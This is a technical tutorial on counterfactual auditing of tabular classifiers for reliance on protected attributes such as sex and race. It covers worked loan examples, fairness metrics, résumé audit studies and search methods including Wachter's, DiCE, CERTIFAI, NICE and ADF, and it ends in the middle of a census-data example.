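# Counterfactual Generation for Auditing Classifiers: Detecting Reliance on Protected Attributes in Tabular and Image Data

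## What a counterfactual audit asks of a classifier

A counterfactual audit tests whether an automated decision depends on a characteristic such as race, sex or age. The auditor takes one input, such as a loan application, creates an altered version called a counterfactual input, and compares the system's decisions on the two. The method comes from field experiments in which researchers sent matched applicants to landlords and employers. Auditors now apply it to software that processes tabular data, where each person is a row of named values, and to software that processes images. Altering a row can be as simple as changing one value. Altering a photograph so that only the person's apparent sex or age changes is much harder, so auditors use generative models, which have learned to produce realistic pictures.

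### Scores, labels and proxies

A classifier takes an input made up of features (income, age, the brightness of each pixel) and returns a label from a short list, such as "approve" or "refuse". Most classifiers work in two steps, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning. A function learned from past cases turns the input into a score, and the label depends on whether the score meets a threshold.

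The choice of that threshold can determine the result of an audit. When the American Civil Liberties Union tested Amazon's face recognition product at its default confidence threshold of 80%, the product wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the testers should have set the threshold at 99% (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021, *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*).

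A protected attribute is a characteristic that the decision is not supposed to depend on. United States law protects race, sex, religion and disability status, among others. A proxy is an unprotected feature that carries information about a protected attribute.

Suppose a bank gives loan applicants one point for each £1,000 of annual income, adds two points for each year in their current job, and subtracts six points if the applicant is a woman. It approves anyone who scores at least 50. Maria earns £42,000 and has held her job for five years, so she scores 42 + 10 − 6 = 46, and the bank refuses her. The formula relies on sex directly because sex is one of its inputs.

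Now suppose the bank deletes the sex field and instead subtracts six points for any gap in employment longer than six months. Maria has such a gap, from the year her child was born, and she still scores 46. If women have these gaps much more often than men, the new formula relies on sex through a proxy.

Deleting the protected attribute is therefore not a reliable way to stop a classifier from using it, because the remaining data usually contain many weak proxies. Barocas and his co-authors give the example of visits to pinterest.com, which had a slight correlation with being female in the United States. One such clue is weak evidence of a person's sex, but a browsing history full of them can identify it with high accuracy. A classifier trained without the sex field can then compute essentially the same function as before. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) describes a similar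 case from 2016, when Amazon used software to choose which areas would get free same-day delivery. The software did not explicitly consider race, but it left out minority neighbourhoods, often where every surrounding neighbourhood was included.

### Change the attribute, or change the decision

One of two ways to audit the bank's original formula is an attribute edit, which here means changing "woman" to "man" in Maria's row, leaving everything else alone, and running the formula again. The score rises to 52 and the label flips to "approve". Because only sex changed, the flip shows that the formula relies directly on sex in Maria's case. The two rows form a discriminatory pair, meaning that they differ only in a protected attribute and receive different labels.

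An auditor learns much less when the label doesn't change. A woman with the same years in her job and an income of £70,000 scores 74, and her male copy scores 80. The bank approves both, although it has taken the same six points off her score. The penalty changes the label only for applicants close to the threshold, which is one reason auditors test many rows and look at scores where they can get them.

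The auditor can also fix the decision and vary the features, looking for the smallest change to Maria's row that would get her the loan. This is called the minimal label-changing edit. Any one of three changes would be enough: £4,000 more income, two more years in her job, or a different sex. Which is smallest depends on the distance function, the rule for measuring the size of a change, and there is no natural way to compare £4,000 with a change of sex.

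Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed edits of this kind as explanations for the people affected. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 and tells them that it would have offered the loan at £45,000. They also noted that such edits could help detect discrimination, within limits. If an edit changes a person's race, the decision for that person depended on race. But an edit describes only some of the features on which a decision depends, so the decision may have depended on race even if the edit leaves it unchanged. In Maria's case, a search that returns "£4,000 more income" therefore doesn't rule out discrimination by the bank.

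The two procedures also differ in what the auditor has to know beforehand. An attribute edit tests a suspicion the auditor already has, while a search can find a feature that nobody had thought to check, which matters most for proxies. The bank's revised formula has no sex field, so the auditor cannot edit it, but a search may well return "remove the employment gap". The auditor then needs evidence from outside the classifier that such gaps are correlated with sex. The auditor could instead try to change Maria's sex together with everything that would have been different had she been a man, but that requires a causal account of how sex affects careers.

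### Why equal rates are not enough

The more familiar way to check a classifier is to compare groups. Measures of group fairness require some rate to be equal across them, and two are especially common. Write A for the protected attribute, Ŷ for the label (1 for "approve") and Y for what really happens (1 if the person repays). Demographic parity requires equal approval rates:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

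Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, requires equal approval rates among people with the same outcome:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

The bank must approve the same share of good borrowers in each group (the true positive rate) and the same share of bad borrowers in each group (the false positive rate).

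Hardt and his co-authors criticized demographic parity for two reasons. A bank can satisfy it by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the approval rates match. And if the groups repay at different rates, it rules out even a classifier that predicts every outcome correctly. Equalized odds avoids the second problem. But they call both measures "oblivious" because they depend only on the joint statistics of label, outcome and group, not on how the classifier arrives at its labels.

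A classifier can rely on sex even when it approves women and men at the same rate. Suppose a bank has four applicants, a woman and a man who rent their homes and a woman and a man who own theirs. The bank approves the woman who rents and the man who owns, and refuses the other two.

| Applicant | Sex | Home | Would repay | Label | Label after changing sex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | woman | rents | yes | approve | refuse |
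| Beth | woman | owns | no | refuse | approve |
| Carl | man | owns | yes | approve | refuse |
| Dev | man | rents | no | refuse | approve |

The bank approves half the women and half the men, so demographic parity holds. In both groups, it approves every applicant who would repay and nobody who would default, so equalized odds holds too. Yet changing the sex field flips all four decisions. The rule favors women with one housing status and men with the other, and the two effects cancel in the totals.

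Hardt and colleagues think a perfectly accurate predictor can hardly count as discriminatory, and the rule is perfectly accurate on these four people. The attribute edit shows only that the labels rely directly on sex. Whether that reliance is permissible is a question for law or policy.

Galhotra and colleagues found that this cancellation also occurs, though less exactly, in trained classifiers. Their tool, Themis, generates random inputs, changes a chosen characteristic in each, and measures the share of inputs whose output changes. They ran it on a decision tree that predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, trained with a method meant to prevent discrimination by gender. The tree's prediction rates for men and women differed by only 0.52 percentage points, but changing gender alone flipped 11.27% of the outputs. The 11.27% is a share of generated inputs,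 not of people in the census. Themis chooses each value at random, whereas age, education and income are correlated in real populations, so some of those inputs may not match any real person.

The mismatch can also run in the other direction. If older applicants have higher incomes and larger savings, a lender that looks only at income and savings will approve them more often, yet editing age will never flip an output. Galhotra and colleagues prove that the gap between groups cannot exceed the share of flipped outputs when both are measured over every possible combination of inputs, but it can among a bank's actual customers, whose characteristics are correlated.

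### Paired testing with people

The logic of the attribute edit predates the software. In the 1940s and 1950s, civic organisations in the United States worked with researchers on studies of discrimination. In the 1970s, the federal housing department sponsored large audits in which Black and white testers went in person to look for homes. Researchers matched the testers as closely as they could, but two people are never identical, and testers who know the purpose of a study may let it affect their behaviour.

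Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan used fictitious résumés instead of testers. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), they adapted 4,870 résumés from those of real job seekers and sent them in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They took distinctively white and distinctively African-American names from Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested and dropped the names that didn't suggest the intended race. They answered most advertisements with two stronger and two weaker résumés, and randomly assigned an African-American name to one of each.

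Résumés with white names drew a callback 9.65% of the time, and those with African-American names 6.45%, a difference of 3.2 percentage points. At these rates, an applicant with a white name could expect one callback for about every 10 résumés sent, and an applicant with an African-American name one for about every 15.

The four résumés sent to each employer were all different, because identical ones would have revealed the experiment. So no employer saw the same applicant under two names. Random assignment means the average gap can be attributed to the names, but it doesn't show that any particular employer discriminated. White applicants received more interest from 111 advertisements and African-American applicants from 46, and some of the differences in each direction will be due to chance.

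Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge other weaknesses. They measured only callbacks, so they could not determine who would have got the job or at what wage. A name only suggests race, some employers may not have noticed the name, and many African-Americans do not have a racially distinctive one.

### What software adds and what it loses

An auditor can give software the same application twice, submitting Maria's row first as a woman's and then as a man's. The auditor knows that no other value has changed and can attribute the result to one identifiable system. Such audits are also easy to run at scale. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of fourteen language models 24,024 pairs of résumés that differed only in name, about ten times as many résumés per model as Bertrand and Mullainathan sent in all.

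Even a large audit needs carefully designed questions. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a replication on language models by Vohra and Ravikiran in which none of 36 planned comparisons survived statistical correction. The choice between asking for ratings and asking for rankings affected the results about as much as the demographic cues did.

Paired testing, designed for human decision-makers, does not transfer fully to software. An employer reading a résumé makes the decision, whereas a classifier is often one step in a longer process. Vecchione and colleagues point to evidence that judges follow the recommendations of risk-assessment software inconsistently, so an audit of the software alone misses what happens after it makes a recommendation. They also note that many high-stakes algorithms take no race or gender input, so the auditor lacks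 the field that paired testing was designed to vary. Finally, a researcher who writes a résumé has to make it believable, but a program that fills in table rows can produce implausible ones unless someone builds in a constraint.

### Kinds of access

How much of this an auditor can do depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, the auditor can only submit inputs and observe outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and its gradients, which measure how much the score would move for a small change in each feature. Casper, Bucknall, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, add a category called outside-the-box access, which covers documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

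For the bank's original formula, the gradient is one point per £1,000 of income, two points per year in the job and minus six for the sex field. An auditor with white-box access could read these values directly. An auditor who can only query the model has to recover them by changing one input at a time and observing the score. If the bank returns only labels, the auditor has to recover them by searching for the income at which "refuse" changes to "approve".

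Attribute edits need only black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least this level of access, partly because software is easy to query repeatedly. A search for a minimal edit can also work with queries alone, but gradients make it far more efficient by showing which way to move.

Some audits require access to a model's internals. Maughan, Ngong and Near (2022), in *Prediction Sensitivity*, train a second model to predict each person's protected status from the other features. They multiply the absolute gradients of the two models feature by feature and sum the products. The sum is high when the features that predict a person's sex also move the classifier's score, so the measure can detect reliance on a proxy such as an employment gap, which editing the sex field would miss. It can also produce false positives, because the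 second model learns correlations that may not be causal. Since the measure needs both models' gradients, Maughan and colleagues concede that journalists and other outsiders cannot use it on a deployed system unless the owner grants them access.

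## Finding the smallest change that flips a tabular decision

An auditor who can see a model's gradients can find the smallest change to a row that flips its label by adapting the usual training procedure. Wachter and colleagues hold the model's weights fixed and adjust one row until its score reaches a chosen value, whereas training adjusts the weights until the scores for a fixed dataset match known outcomes.

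### Closeness to the target against distance from the original

They look for the altered row x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original row, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered row x′, and y′ is the target score. The squared term penalizes scores far from the target, the distance function d penalizes changes to the row, and λ sets the weight of the squared term relative to the distance. Wachter and colleagues solve for x′, then raise λ and solve again until the score is close enough to the target.

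Maria, the loan applicant from the previous section, scores 46 and needs 50. Suppose only her income can change and £10,000 counts as one unit of distance. At λ = 0.01 the best option is to leave her income unchanged, because any raise would add more to the distance penalty than it would take off the penalty for missing the target. At λ = 0.05 the best edit is a raise of £3,000, at 0.5 it is £3,900, and at 5 it is £3,990. As λ grows, the raise approaches £4,000 but never reaches it, so the method needs a tolerance around the target score.

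When the classifier is a neural network, the search can stop at an edit that no small adjustment improves, even though a better edit exists. Wachter and colleagues therefore start the search from several random rows and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

For the distance they suggest

d(x, x′) = sum over features k of |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

A feature's median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance between each person's value and the feature's median. If half of all applicants earn within £10,000 of the median income, the MAD of income is £10,000. Dividing each feature's change by its MAD makes a change of a given size count for less in features that vary more, and a few extreme values hardly affect the MAD.

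Suppose the MAD of years in the current job is four. Then £4,000 more income is a distance of 0.4 for Maria and two more years in her job is a distance of 0.5, so the search returns the income. Any mixture of the two has a distance above 0.4, which is why this measure tends to change few features. If each term is squared before adding, two small changes can give a smaller total than one large one, and the answer becomes about £2,440 more income plus nine more months in the job. The answer also depends on the scaling. If the MAD of income were £5,000, the raise would be a distance of 0.8 and the absolute distance would favour the two extra years, even though the bank's formula is the same in every case.

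### Five law students

Wachter and colleagues tested three distance measures on law student records, which fairness researchers often use because classifiers trained on them are biased against Black students. A small neural network with two hidden layers of 20 units predicts first-year grades from three features: earlier grade-point average (GPA), entrance exam score, and race, with 0 for white and 1 for Black. For each of five students, the search looks for the nearest row with a predicted score of 0, which means an average student. Students 1 and 2 start above average, so their edits lower their predicted scores.

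Each cell below gives GPA, exam score and race.

| Student | Predicted score | Original row | Squared distance | Squared, scaled by standard deviation | Absolute, scaled by MAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.17 | 3.1, 39.0, 0 | 3.0, 39.0, 0.3 | 3.0, 37.0, 0.2 | 3.1, 35.0, 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 3.7, 48.0, 0 | 3.5, 47.9, 0.9 | 3.5, 39.5, 0.4 | 3.7, 33.5, 0.0 |
| 3 | −0.77 | 3.3, 28.0, 1 | 3.5, 28.1, −0.3 | 3.5, 39.8, 0.4 | 3.3, 34.4, 0.1 |
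| 4 | −0.83 | 2.4, 28.5, 1 | 2.6, 28.6, −0.4 | 2.7, 37.4, 0.2 | 2.4, 39.3, 0.2 |
| 5 | −0.57 | 2.7, 18.3, 0 | 2.9, 18.4, −1.0 | 2.8, 28.1, −0.4 | 2.7, 35.8, 0.1 |

The search treats race as an ordinary number, so most of the values it finds, such as 0.3 or −1.0, don't correspond to any race. The direction of the change is still informative under the plain squared distance. The search raised the race value for the two students whose prediction had to fall and lowered it for the three whose prediction had to rise.

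Wachter and colleagues clamp race by running the search once with it fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, then keeping the result closer to the original. Merely limiting race to the range from 0 to 1 would remove the negative values but leave the fractions.

| Student | Squared distance | Squared, scaled by standard deviation | Absolute, scaled by MAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.5, 38.4, 0 | 3.0, 34.0, 0 | 3.1, 34.0, 0 |
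| 2 | −1.6, 45.9, 0 | 3.5, 33.1, 0 | 3.7, 32.4, 0 |
| 3 | 5.3, 28.9, 0 | 3.4, 33.4, 0 | 3.3, 33.5, 0 |
| 4 | 4.8, 29.4, 0 | 2.6, 35.7, 0 | 2.4, 35.8, 0 |
| 5 | 8.4, 20.6, 0 | 2.9, 34.1, 0 | 2.7, 34.9, 0 |

Race now takes only valid values, but the unscaled squared distance produces GPAs of −1.6 and 8.4 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to about 4. This happens because it counts one point of GPA the same as one point on the exam, although exam scores vary over a much wider range. Scaling by the standard deviation brings the GPAs back into the normal range, and with the MAD distance they do not change at all.

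The choice of distance has less effect on whose race changes. Without the clamp, both squared distances changed the race value for all five students, and the MAD distance changed it for four. With the clamp, students 3 and 4 switched from Black to white under all three distances, and no white student switched to Black.

The result for student 2 is odd. Without the clamp, minimizing the squared distance produced an average prediction by setting race to 0.9 and barely changing anything else. A run with race fixed at 1 should therefore have found a much smaller change than one that lowers the GPA to −1.6. Perhaps that run failed to converge. Either way, we can infer little about the network from the absence of a race change for student 2.

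*Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (Russell, 2019) gives a more general reason why a search can miss such changes. Only 6% of the people in this dataset identified as Black, so a distance that divides each feature by its spread treats a change of race as large. The standard deviation of a column of zeros and ones is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of ones. That is 0.24 when p is 6% and 0.5 when the groups are equal in size, so a change of race adds 4.2 units to the distance in this dataset and would add 2 in an evenly split one. The smaller the minority, the more easily a search can miss a classifier's reliance on membership of it. The MAD of a two-valued column is always zero and so can't be used as a divisor, so Russell substitutes a rescaled standard deviation.

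### Exact search when features are categories

Clamping takes a separate run for every combination of categories, which means two runs for the law students and, according to Russell, about four million for a home-loan dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO. One column in the FICO dataset records the months since a borrower's last missed payment, but it can also contain special codes, such as −9 for a person with no credit bureau record. A change from 7 to −9 therefore alters the borrower's situation far more than a change from 7 months to 8.

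Russell's method handles columns that mix ordinary numbers with special codes. It applies to linear classifiers, whose score is a weighted sum of the features. The method splits each mixed column into one ordinary number and a set of on-off switches, one per code. A gradient search could turn on several switches at once and describe a borrower who cannot exist, so Russell adds constraints that force every switch to be 0 or 1 and allow exactly one state per column. Minimizing a weighted sum of changes under these constraints is a mixed-integer program, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, and standard solvers can find its true minimum. The altered row must cross the decision threshold but doesn't have to reach an exact score, because flipping one switch can move the score well past the threshold.

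To get further edits, Russell forbids the changes in the last answer and solves again. Applied to the same five law students, with a logistic regression in place of the neural network, this gave:

- **Student 1** would fall below average with an exam score of 33.9, or a GPA of 2.5, or by being Black.
- **Student 2** would fall below average with an exam score of 32.3, or by being Black.
- **Student 3** would rise above average with an exam score of 31.6 and by not being Black.
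- **Student 4** would rise above average with an exam score of 38.8 and by not being Black.
- **Student 5** would rise above average with an exam score of 36.4.

Race now appears in the edits for four students, including the two white students whose earlier edits did not involve it. The classifiers differ, so this is not a clean comparison of the two searches. But Russell persuasively warns that if the racial bias had been slightly weaker, changing the exam score might always have required a smaller edit, and the earlier search might never have revealed the bias.

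### Several edits from one search

Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, use gradients to find a whole set of edits together. Their tool, DiCE, chooses k altered rows c₁ to c_k that minimize

(1/k) Σ loss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ · det(K)

The first two terms average the miss and the distance over the set. K is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is 1 / (1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)). With two edits, its determinant, det(K), is 1 − a², where a is the entry for that pair. Identical edits give a = 1 and a determinant of 0, while edits far apart give a determinant close to 1, so subtracting this term rewards variety.

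DiCE's loss also differs from Wachter's squared error. It falls to zero once the score is safely past the threshold, since pushing the score further would only make the edit larger. DiCE scales distances by MAD for numerical features. For categorical features, the distance is 1 if the value has changed and 0 if it hasn't, regardless of how hard the change would be in real life.

DiCE as first published needs a differentiable model, one whose score changes smoothly with small changes in the input. The software can now also run without one by sampling altered rows at random, as in *Fair Recourse for All* (Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues, 2026).

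### Searching with queries alone

Many of the best classifiers for tabular data combine large numbers of decision trees, and gradients are little help with these. When a tree compares income with a cut-off, the score stays the same as income rises until it passes the cut-off, and then the score jumps. Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2021) point out in *NICE* that estimating gradients numerically for such models is slow.

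Genetic search avoids gradients by breeding candidate rows. Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh (2019), in *CERTIFAI*, define the fitness of a candidate as 1 / d(x, c), where c is the candidate row, so the closest candidate is the fittest. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Generate random rows and keep those to which the classifier gives a different label from the original.
2. Select the fittest.
3. Change some feature values at random in a share of them (mutation), and swap values between pairs in another share (crossover).
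4. Discard any row whose label has gone back to the original, and score the rest.
5. Repeat for a set number of generations and return the fittest row, or several that change different features.

On Adult, a census dataset that records whether people earn more than $50,000, the search used 1,000 candidates and 500 generations. The distance is a weighted average of normalized absolute changes in numerical features and mismatches in categorical features, with each type weighted by its share of the features. The method needs only the classifier's labels.

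CERTIFAI's genetic search does not guarantee the smallest edit, however. *GeCo* (2021), which describes a rival genetic method, argues that CERTIFAI's result depends heavily on its starting population. GeCo starts from the original row and tries changing a few features first. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) adds that a fitness function based only on distance doesn't account for how many features change.

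NICE starts by finding the training row most similar to the original among those that have the other label and that the classifier labels correctly. It then copies that row's values into the original one at a time. According to *counterfactuals* (2023), a paper on a software package that includes NICE, each round tries every possible single-value replacement, keeps the best, and stops if the label has flipped. "Best" can mean fewest changes, shortest distance or greatest plausibility. The search always finds a counterfactual, because copying every value reproduces the neighbour, whose label is already different. NICE handles categorical features and works with any classifier. In tests on 40 datasets, Brughmans and colleagues found that more plausible edits tended to move further from the original row or to change more features.

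The neighbour NICE copies from limits what an audit can find. Suppose the approved applicant most like Maria is a woman who earns £45,000, has six years in her job and scores 51. Copying only the income takes Maria to 49 and copying only the job years takes her to 48, so NICE copies both. It cannot show that being a man would have been enough, because the neighbour is also a woman. The neighbour will often be the same sex as the applicant, because NICE divides numerical differences by the feature's full range, so if a mismatch in sex counts as 1, it weighs as much as the gap between the lowest and highest incomes in the data. An auditor could avoid this problem by also searching from the nearest approved man.

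### Generators trained on the data

Apart from NICE, these methods do little to check whether the altered row resembles any real person. Newer methods train a generative model on the data and use it to keep edits realistic.

*Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (Zhang, Barr and Paisley, 2025) uses a diffusion model, a network trained to undo random noise that has been added to real rows in many small steps. To make a counterfactual, the method adds noise to the applicant's row and then removes it step by step, using the classifier's gradient at each step to move the row towards the target label. Categories have no gradient, so the method temporarily replaces each one with a set of shares, such as 0.8 for a short loan and 0.2 for a long one. A "temperature" controls how close the shares are to 0 or 1. It starts high, because gradients become unstable at low temperatures, and falls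 as the steps proceed. At the end, the method chooses the category with the largest share.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two lending datasets, Adult, and a dataset of law school test results. It flipped the label for 94% to 99% of rows, against 57% to 73% for Wachter's search run with a software library's default settings. Its edits were larger on all four datasets. On Adult, the average distance across numerical features was 0.85, against 0.27 for Wachter's. The altered rows looked more like real members of the target class, which they consider worth the larger edits.

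On one of the lending datasets, the classifier relied mainly on an applicant's credit score. The other methods changed the credit score and ignored the length of the loan, while the diffusion model changed both. Zhang and colleagues consider this an advantage because the edited rows then match the mix of values in the target class. An auditor may disagree. If most high earners in the data are men, the same tendency could turn a woman into a man even when the label would flip without that change. The auditor would have to change the sex back and see whether the label flips back too.

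Equally accurate classifiers often disagree about unusual rows. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (Tan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents DensityFlow, which steers edits towards regions where the data are dense. It trains a stand-in network to sort rows into the real classes plus one extra class of random noise. The stand-in's raw score for class k, minus its raw score for noise, equals log p(x | k) plus a constant, where p(x | k) is the density of class k at row x. A second network moves the applicant's row along a smooth path to the target label, with penalties for a long path and for ending where data are thin. The stand-in supplies the gradients, so DensityFlow needs only predictions from the real classifier, which can be a set of decision trees.

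The tests used seven classifiers of different kinds, three of them tree-based, and measured how often an edit got the target label, averaged over the seven. On Adult, DensityFlow succeeded 90.1% of the time, against 75.2% for the best rival method, but its rate dropped to 81.5% without the density penalty. DensityFlow also led on Compas, a criminal justice dataset (72.9% against 61.0%), and Blood, a small medical dataset (66.2% against 50.9%), but was slightly behind on HELOC, a home-credit dataset (75.7% against 76.5%).

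These figures measure how reliable an edit is as advice, but an edit that works on seven classifiers may miss behavior specific to the one being audited. Tan and colleagues caution that historical data may contain few people from some groups, and a search that avoids regions with little data could avoid those people too.

These methods return similar answers. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, place nearly all existing tools in a single family, whose output is a set of new feature values that changes the label of the particular row being explained. In practice, the methods differ in which classifiers and features they can handle.

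| Source | Search | Categorical features | Tree-based classifiers | What it needs from the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wachter and colleagues | gradient descent | one run per combination | no | gradients |
| Russell | mixed-integer program | yes | no, linear only | weights |
| Mothilal and colleagues | gradient descent for a set (DiCE) | yes | not as first published | gradients |
| Sharma and colleagues | genetic (CERTIFAI) | yes | yes | labels |
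| Brughmans and colleagues | nearest real row (NICE) | yes | yes | scores, plus training data |
| Zhang and colleagues | guided diffusion | yes | no | gradients, plus training data |
| Tan and colleagues | density-guided path (DensityFlow) | as standardized numbers | yes | labels, plus training data |

### Why an audit leaves protected attributes free

Most of these tools are meant to advise people whom a classifier has turned down, and telling Maria that the decision would change if she were a man does not help her. The tools therefore let the user freeze features. CERTIFAI can hold race at its original value, DiCE accepts a list of features it may change, and the diffusion method uses a mask to keep the other features fixed. Ezzeddine and colleagues built a tool that changes only features a person can act on, and they restricted DiCE in the same way when they compared the two.

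An auditor who freezes sex cannot find the result they are looking for, which is that the bank would have approved a man with Maria's income and job history.

An auditor can compare a search that freezes the protected attribute with one that leaves it free to change. Sharma and colleagues took 100 people from Adult with unfavourable predictions and ran CERTIFAI with race or gender frozen and then free. For one person, freeing race cut the distance to a favourable prediction from 1.59 to 1.15 (the fitness rose from 0.63 to 0.87). For another, freeing gender cut the distance from 2.44 to 1.61. A third person's result did not change. Sharma and colleagues call the average of such distances over a group its burden. A free search can reach every row that a frozen one can, so an exact search would never do worse when free. But CERTIFAI's genetic search is partly random, so a small gap between two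 single runs could be chance.

A search that is allowed to change the protected attribute may still not do so. If half the bank's applicants are women, changing Maria's sex adds 2 units to the distance when scaled by standard deviation, while the extra £4,000 of income adds only 0.4 when scaled by a MAD of £10,000, so the search would still return the income change. The auditor can give the protected attribute less weight in the distance, forbid the income change and search again as Russell does, or ask for a diverse set of counterfactuals. In Mothilal and colleagues' experiments, some of the edits that DiCE produced did change race or gender.

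The search also needs to be able to change proxies for protected attributes. Maria cannot undo the employment gap that the bank's revised formula penalizes, so a tool built to advise her would probably hold it fixed, and an auditor using that tool would never see the edit that removes it.

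## Guided search for pairs that differ only in a protected attribute

An auditor who already suspects the bank of using sex can search for applicants whose label flips when only their sex is changed, instead of hoping that the smallest edit will involve sex. Software engineers, who built most of the tools for this guided search, call it fairness testing.

Write x_1 to x_n for the features of a row x, P for the set of protected features and D for the classifier. Two rows x and x′ form a discriminatory pair if

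- x_p ≠ x′_p for at least one protected feature p in P
- x_q = x′_q for every unprotected feature q
- D(x) ≠ D(x′)

Every value has to lie in its feature's allowed range, but neither row has to describe a real person. Because the unprotected features stay fixed, a pair can show direct reliance on the protected attribute but not reliance through a proxy such as an employment gap.

An auditor can easily check one row by trying the other protected values, but finding a row worth checking is harder. Under the bank's original formula, a woman scores six points less than her male copy, so the two get different decisions only if her score is at least 44 and below 50. If she has been in her job for five years, she must earn at least £40,000 and less than £46,000. With more features, there are far too many rows to check one by one. Du and Chen (2025), in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, counted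 the possible rows in eight widely used datasets and found between 9.2 million and about 4 quadrillion per dataset.

### Random, two-phase and symbolic search

Themis, the 2017 tool from Galhotra and colleagues, picks every value at random. It doesn't use the result from one row to choose the next, so it wastes most of its checks on applicants far from the threshold.

In 2018, Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay split the search into two phases. Their tool, Aequitas, samples at random until it has some discriminatory rows, then changes unprotected features of those rows to find more. Later tools kept these two phases, now usually called global and local. Aequitas keeps a probability of choosing each feature to change, and raises it when changing that feature produces another pair. It uses the same probabilities for every row, although the feature that matters for one applicant may not matter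 for another. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *MAFT* that Aequitas keeps reinforcing its past choices and ends up generating the same rows again.

Symbolic Generation (SG), also from 2018, avoids much of this repetition. It fits a small decision tree to the model's behaviour around one row. Each path through the tree is a list of conditions, such as "income below £45,000 and at least three years in the job". SG reverses one condition and uses a constraint solver to find a row that satisfies the new list, which moves the search to a different branch. However, fitting trees and solving constraints is slow, and a small tree approximates a neural network poorly.

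### Moving both twins towards the threshold

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*, took their guidance from the network's own gradients. Their tool is called Adversarial Discrimination Finder, or ADF, and its first version appeared in 2020. It adapts a method for making adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model mislabels them. The simplest such attack computes

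x_adv = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

The loss measures how wrong the model's output is. The attack moves every feature by the same amount, ε, in whichever direction increases the loss.

Used on a single row, this can step right over a discriminatory pair. Take a woman who earns £30,000 and has five years in her job. She scores 34 and her male copy, or twin, scores 40. A step that adds 20 points gets both of them approved, and the auditor sees no difference. ADF therefore uses the gradients of both twins and moves them together in small steps. Its global phase works as follows:

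1. Choose a seed row from the real data.
2. Try every other combination of protected values. If one changes the label, save the row and go to the next seed.
3. Otherwise, choose the twin whose output differs most from the seed's.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss for both rows and compare the signs, feature by feature.
5. Where the signs agree, move that feature by one unit in that direction in both rows. Leave the other features alone.
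6. Clip any value that has left its allowed range back to the nearest end of the range.
7. Repeat from step 2, up to ten times.

For the woman above and her male twin, more income and more years in the job both raise the score. Each step adds £1,000 and one year, which together are worth three points. After four steps, the woman's score has risen from 34 to 46 and the man's from 40 to 52, so the bank refuses her and approves him.

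Zhang and colleagues justify step 5 by arguing that it can widen the gap between the twins' outputs. The bank example suggests a simpler reason. Features with agreeing signs move both scores in the same direction, which brings the pair to the threshold, where the existing gap is enough to separate the labels.

The local phase has the opposite aim. ADF already has a pair with different labels and wants to change the rows without losing the difference, so it prefers features that hardly affect the output. It picks each unprotected feature i with a probability proportional to

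1 / (|g_i| + |g′_i|)

where g and g′ are the gradients of the two rows. It then adds or subtracts one unit at random and checks the new row. In the bank's formula, a year in the job is worth twice as much as £1,000 of income, so ADF would pick income two thirds of the time.

### A pair from the census data

Zhang and colleagues work through an example from Adult, the census income dataset. Each person is a row of 13 numbers. The ninth, in bold below, is gender, with 1 for male and 0 for female. The twelfth is weekly working hours and the last is a code for native country.

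| Stage | Row |
| --- | --- |
| Seed, a man | 4, 0, 6, 6, 0, 1, 2, 1, **1**, 0, 0, 40, 100 |
| His female twin | 4, 0, 6, 6, 0, 1, 2, 1, **0**, 0, 0, 40, 100 |
| Direction of the step | 0, 1, 0, 0, −1, 1, −1, 0, **1**, 0, 0, 1, −1 |
| The man after the step | 4, 1, 6, 6, 0, 2, 1, 1, **1**, 0, 0, 41, 39 |
| The woman after the step | 4, 1, 6, 6, 0, 2, 1, 1, **0**, 0, 0, 41, 39 |

The first two rows get the same label, so the seed is not discriminatory. The algorithm ignores the 1 in the gender position of the direction vector because it changes only unprotected features. After the step, ADF clips the fifth value from −1 to 0 and the last from 99 to 39, the highest country code. In the original data, 100 meant that the country was missing, so the search has given this man a country that his record lacked. After this one step, the network gives the man and the woman different labels.

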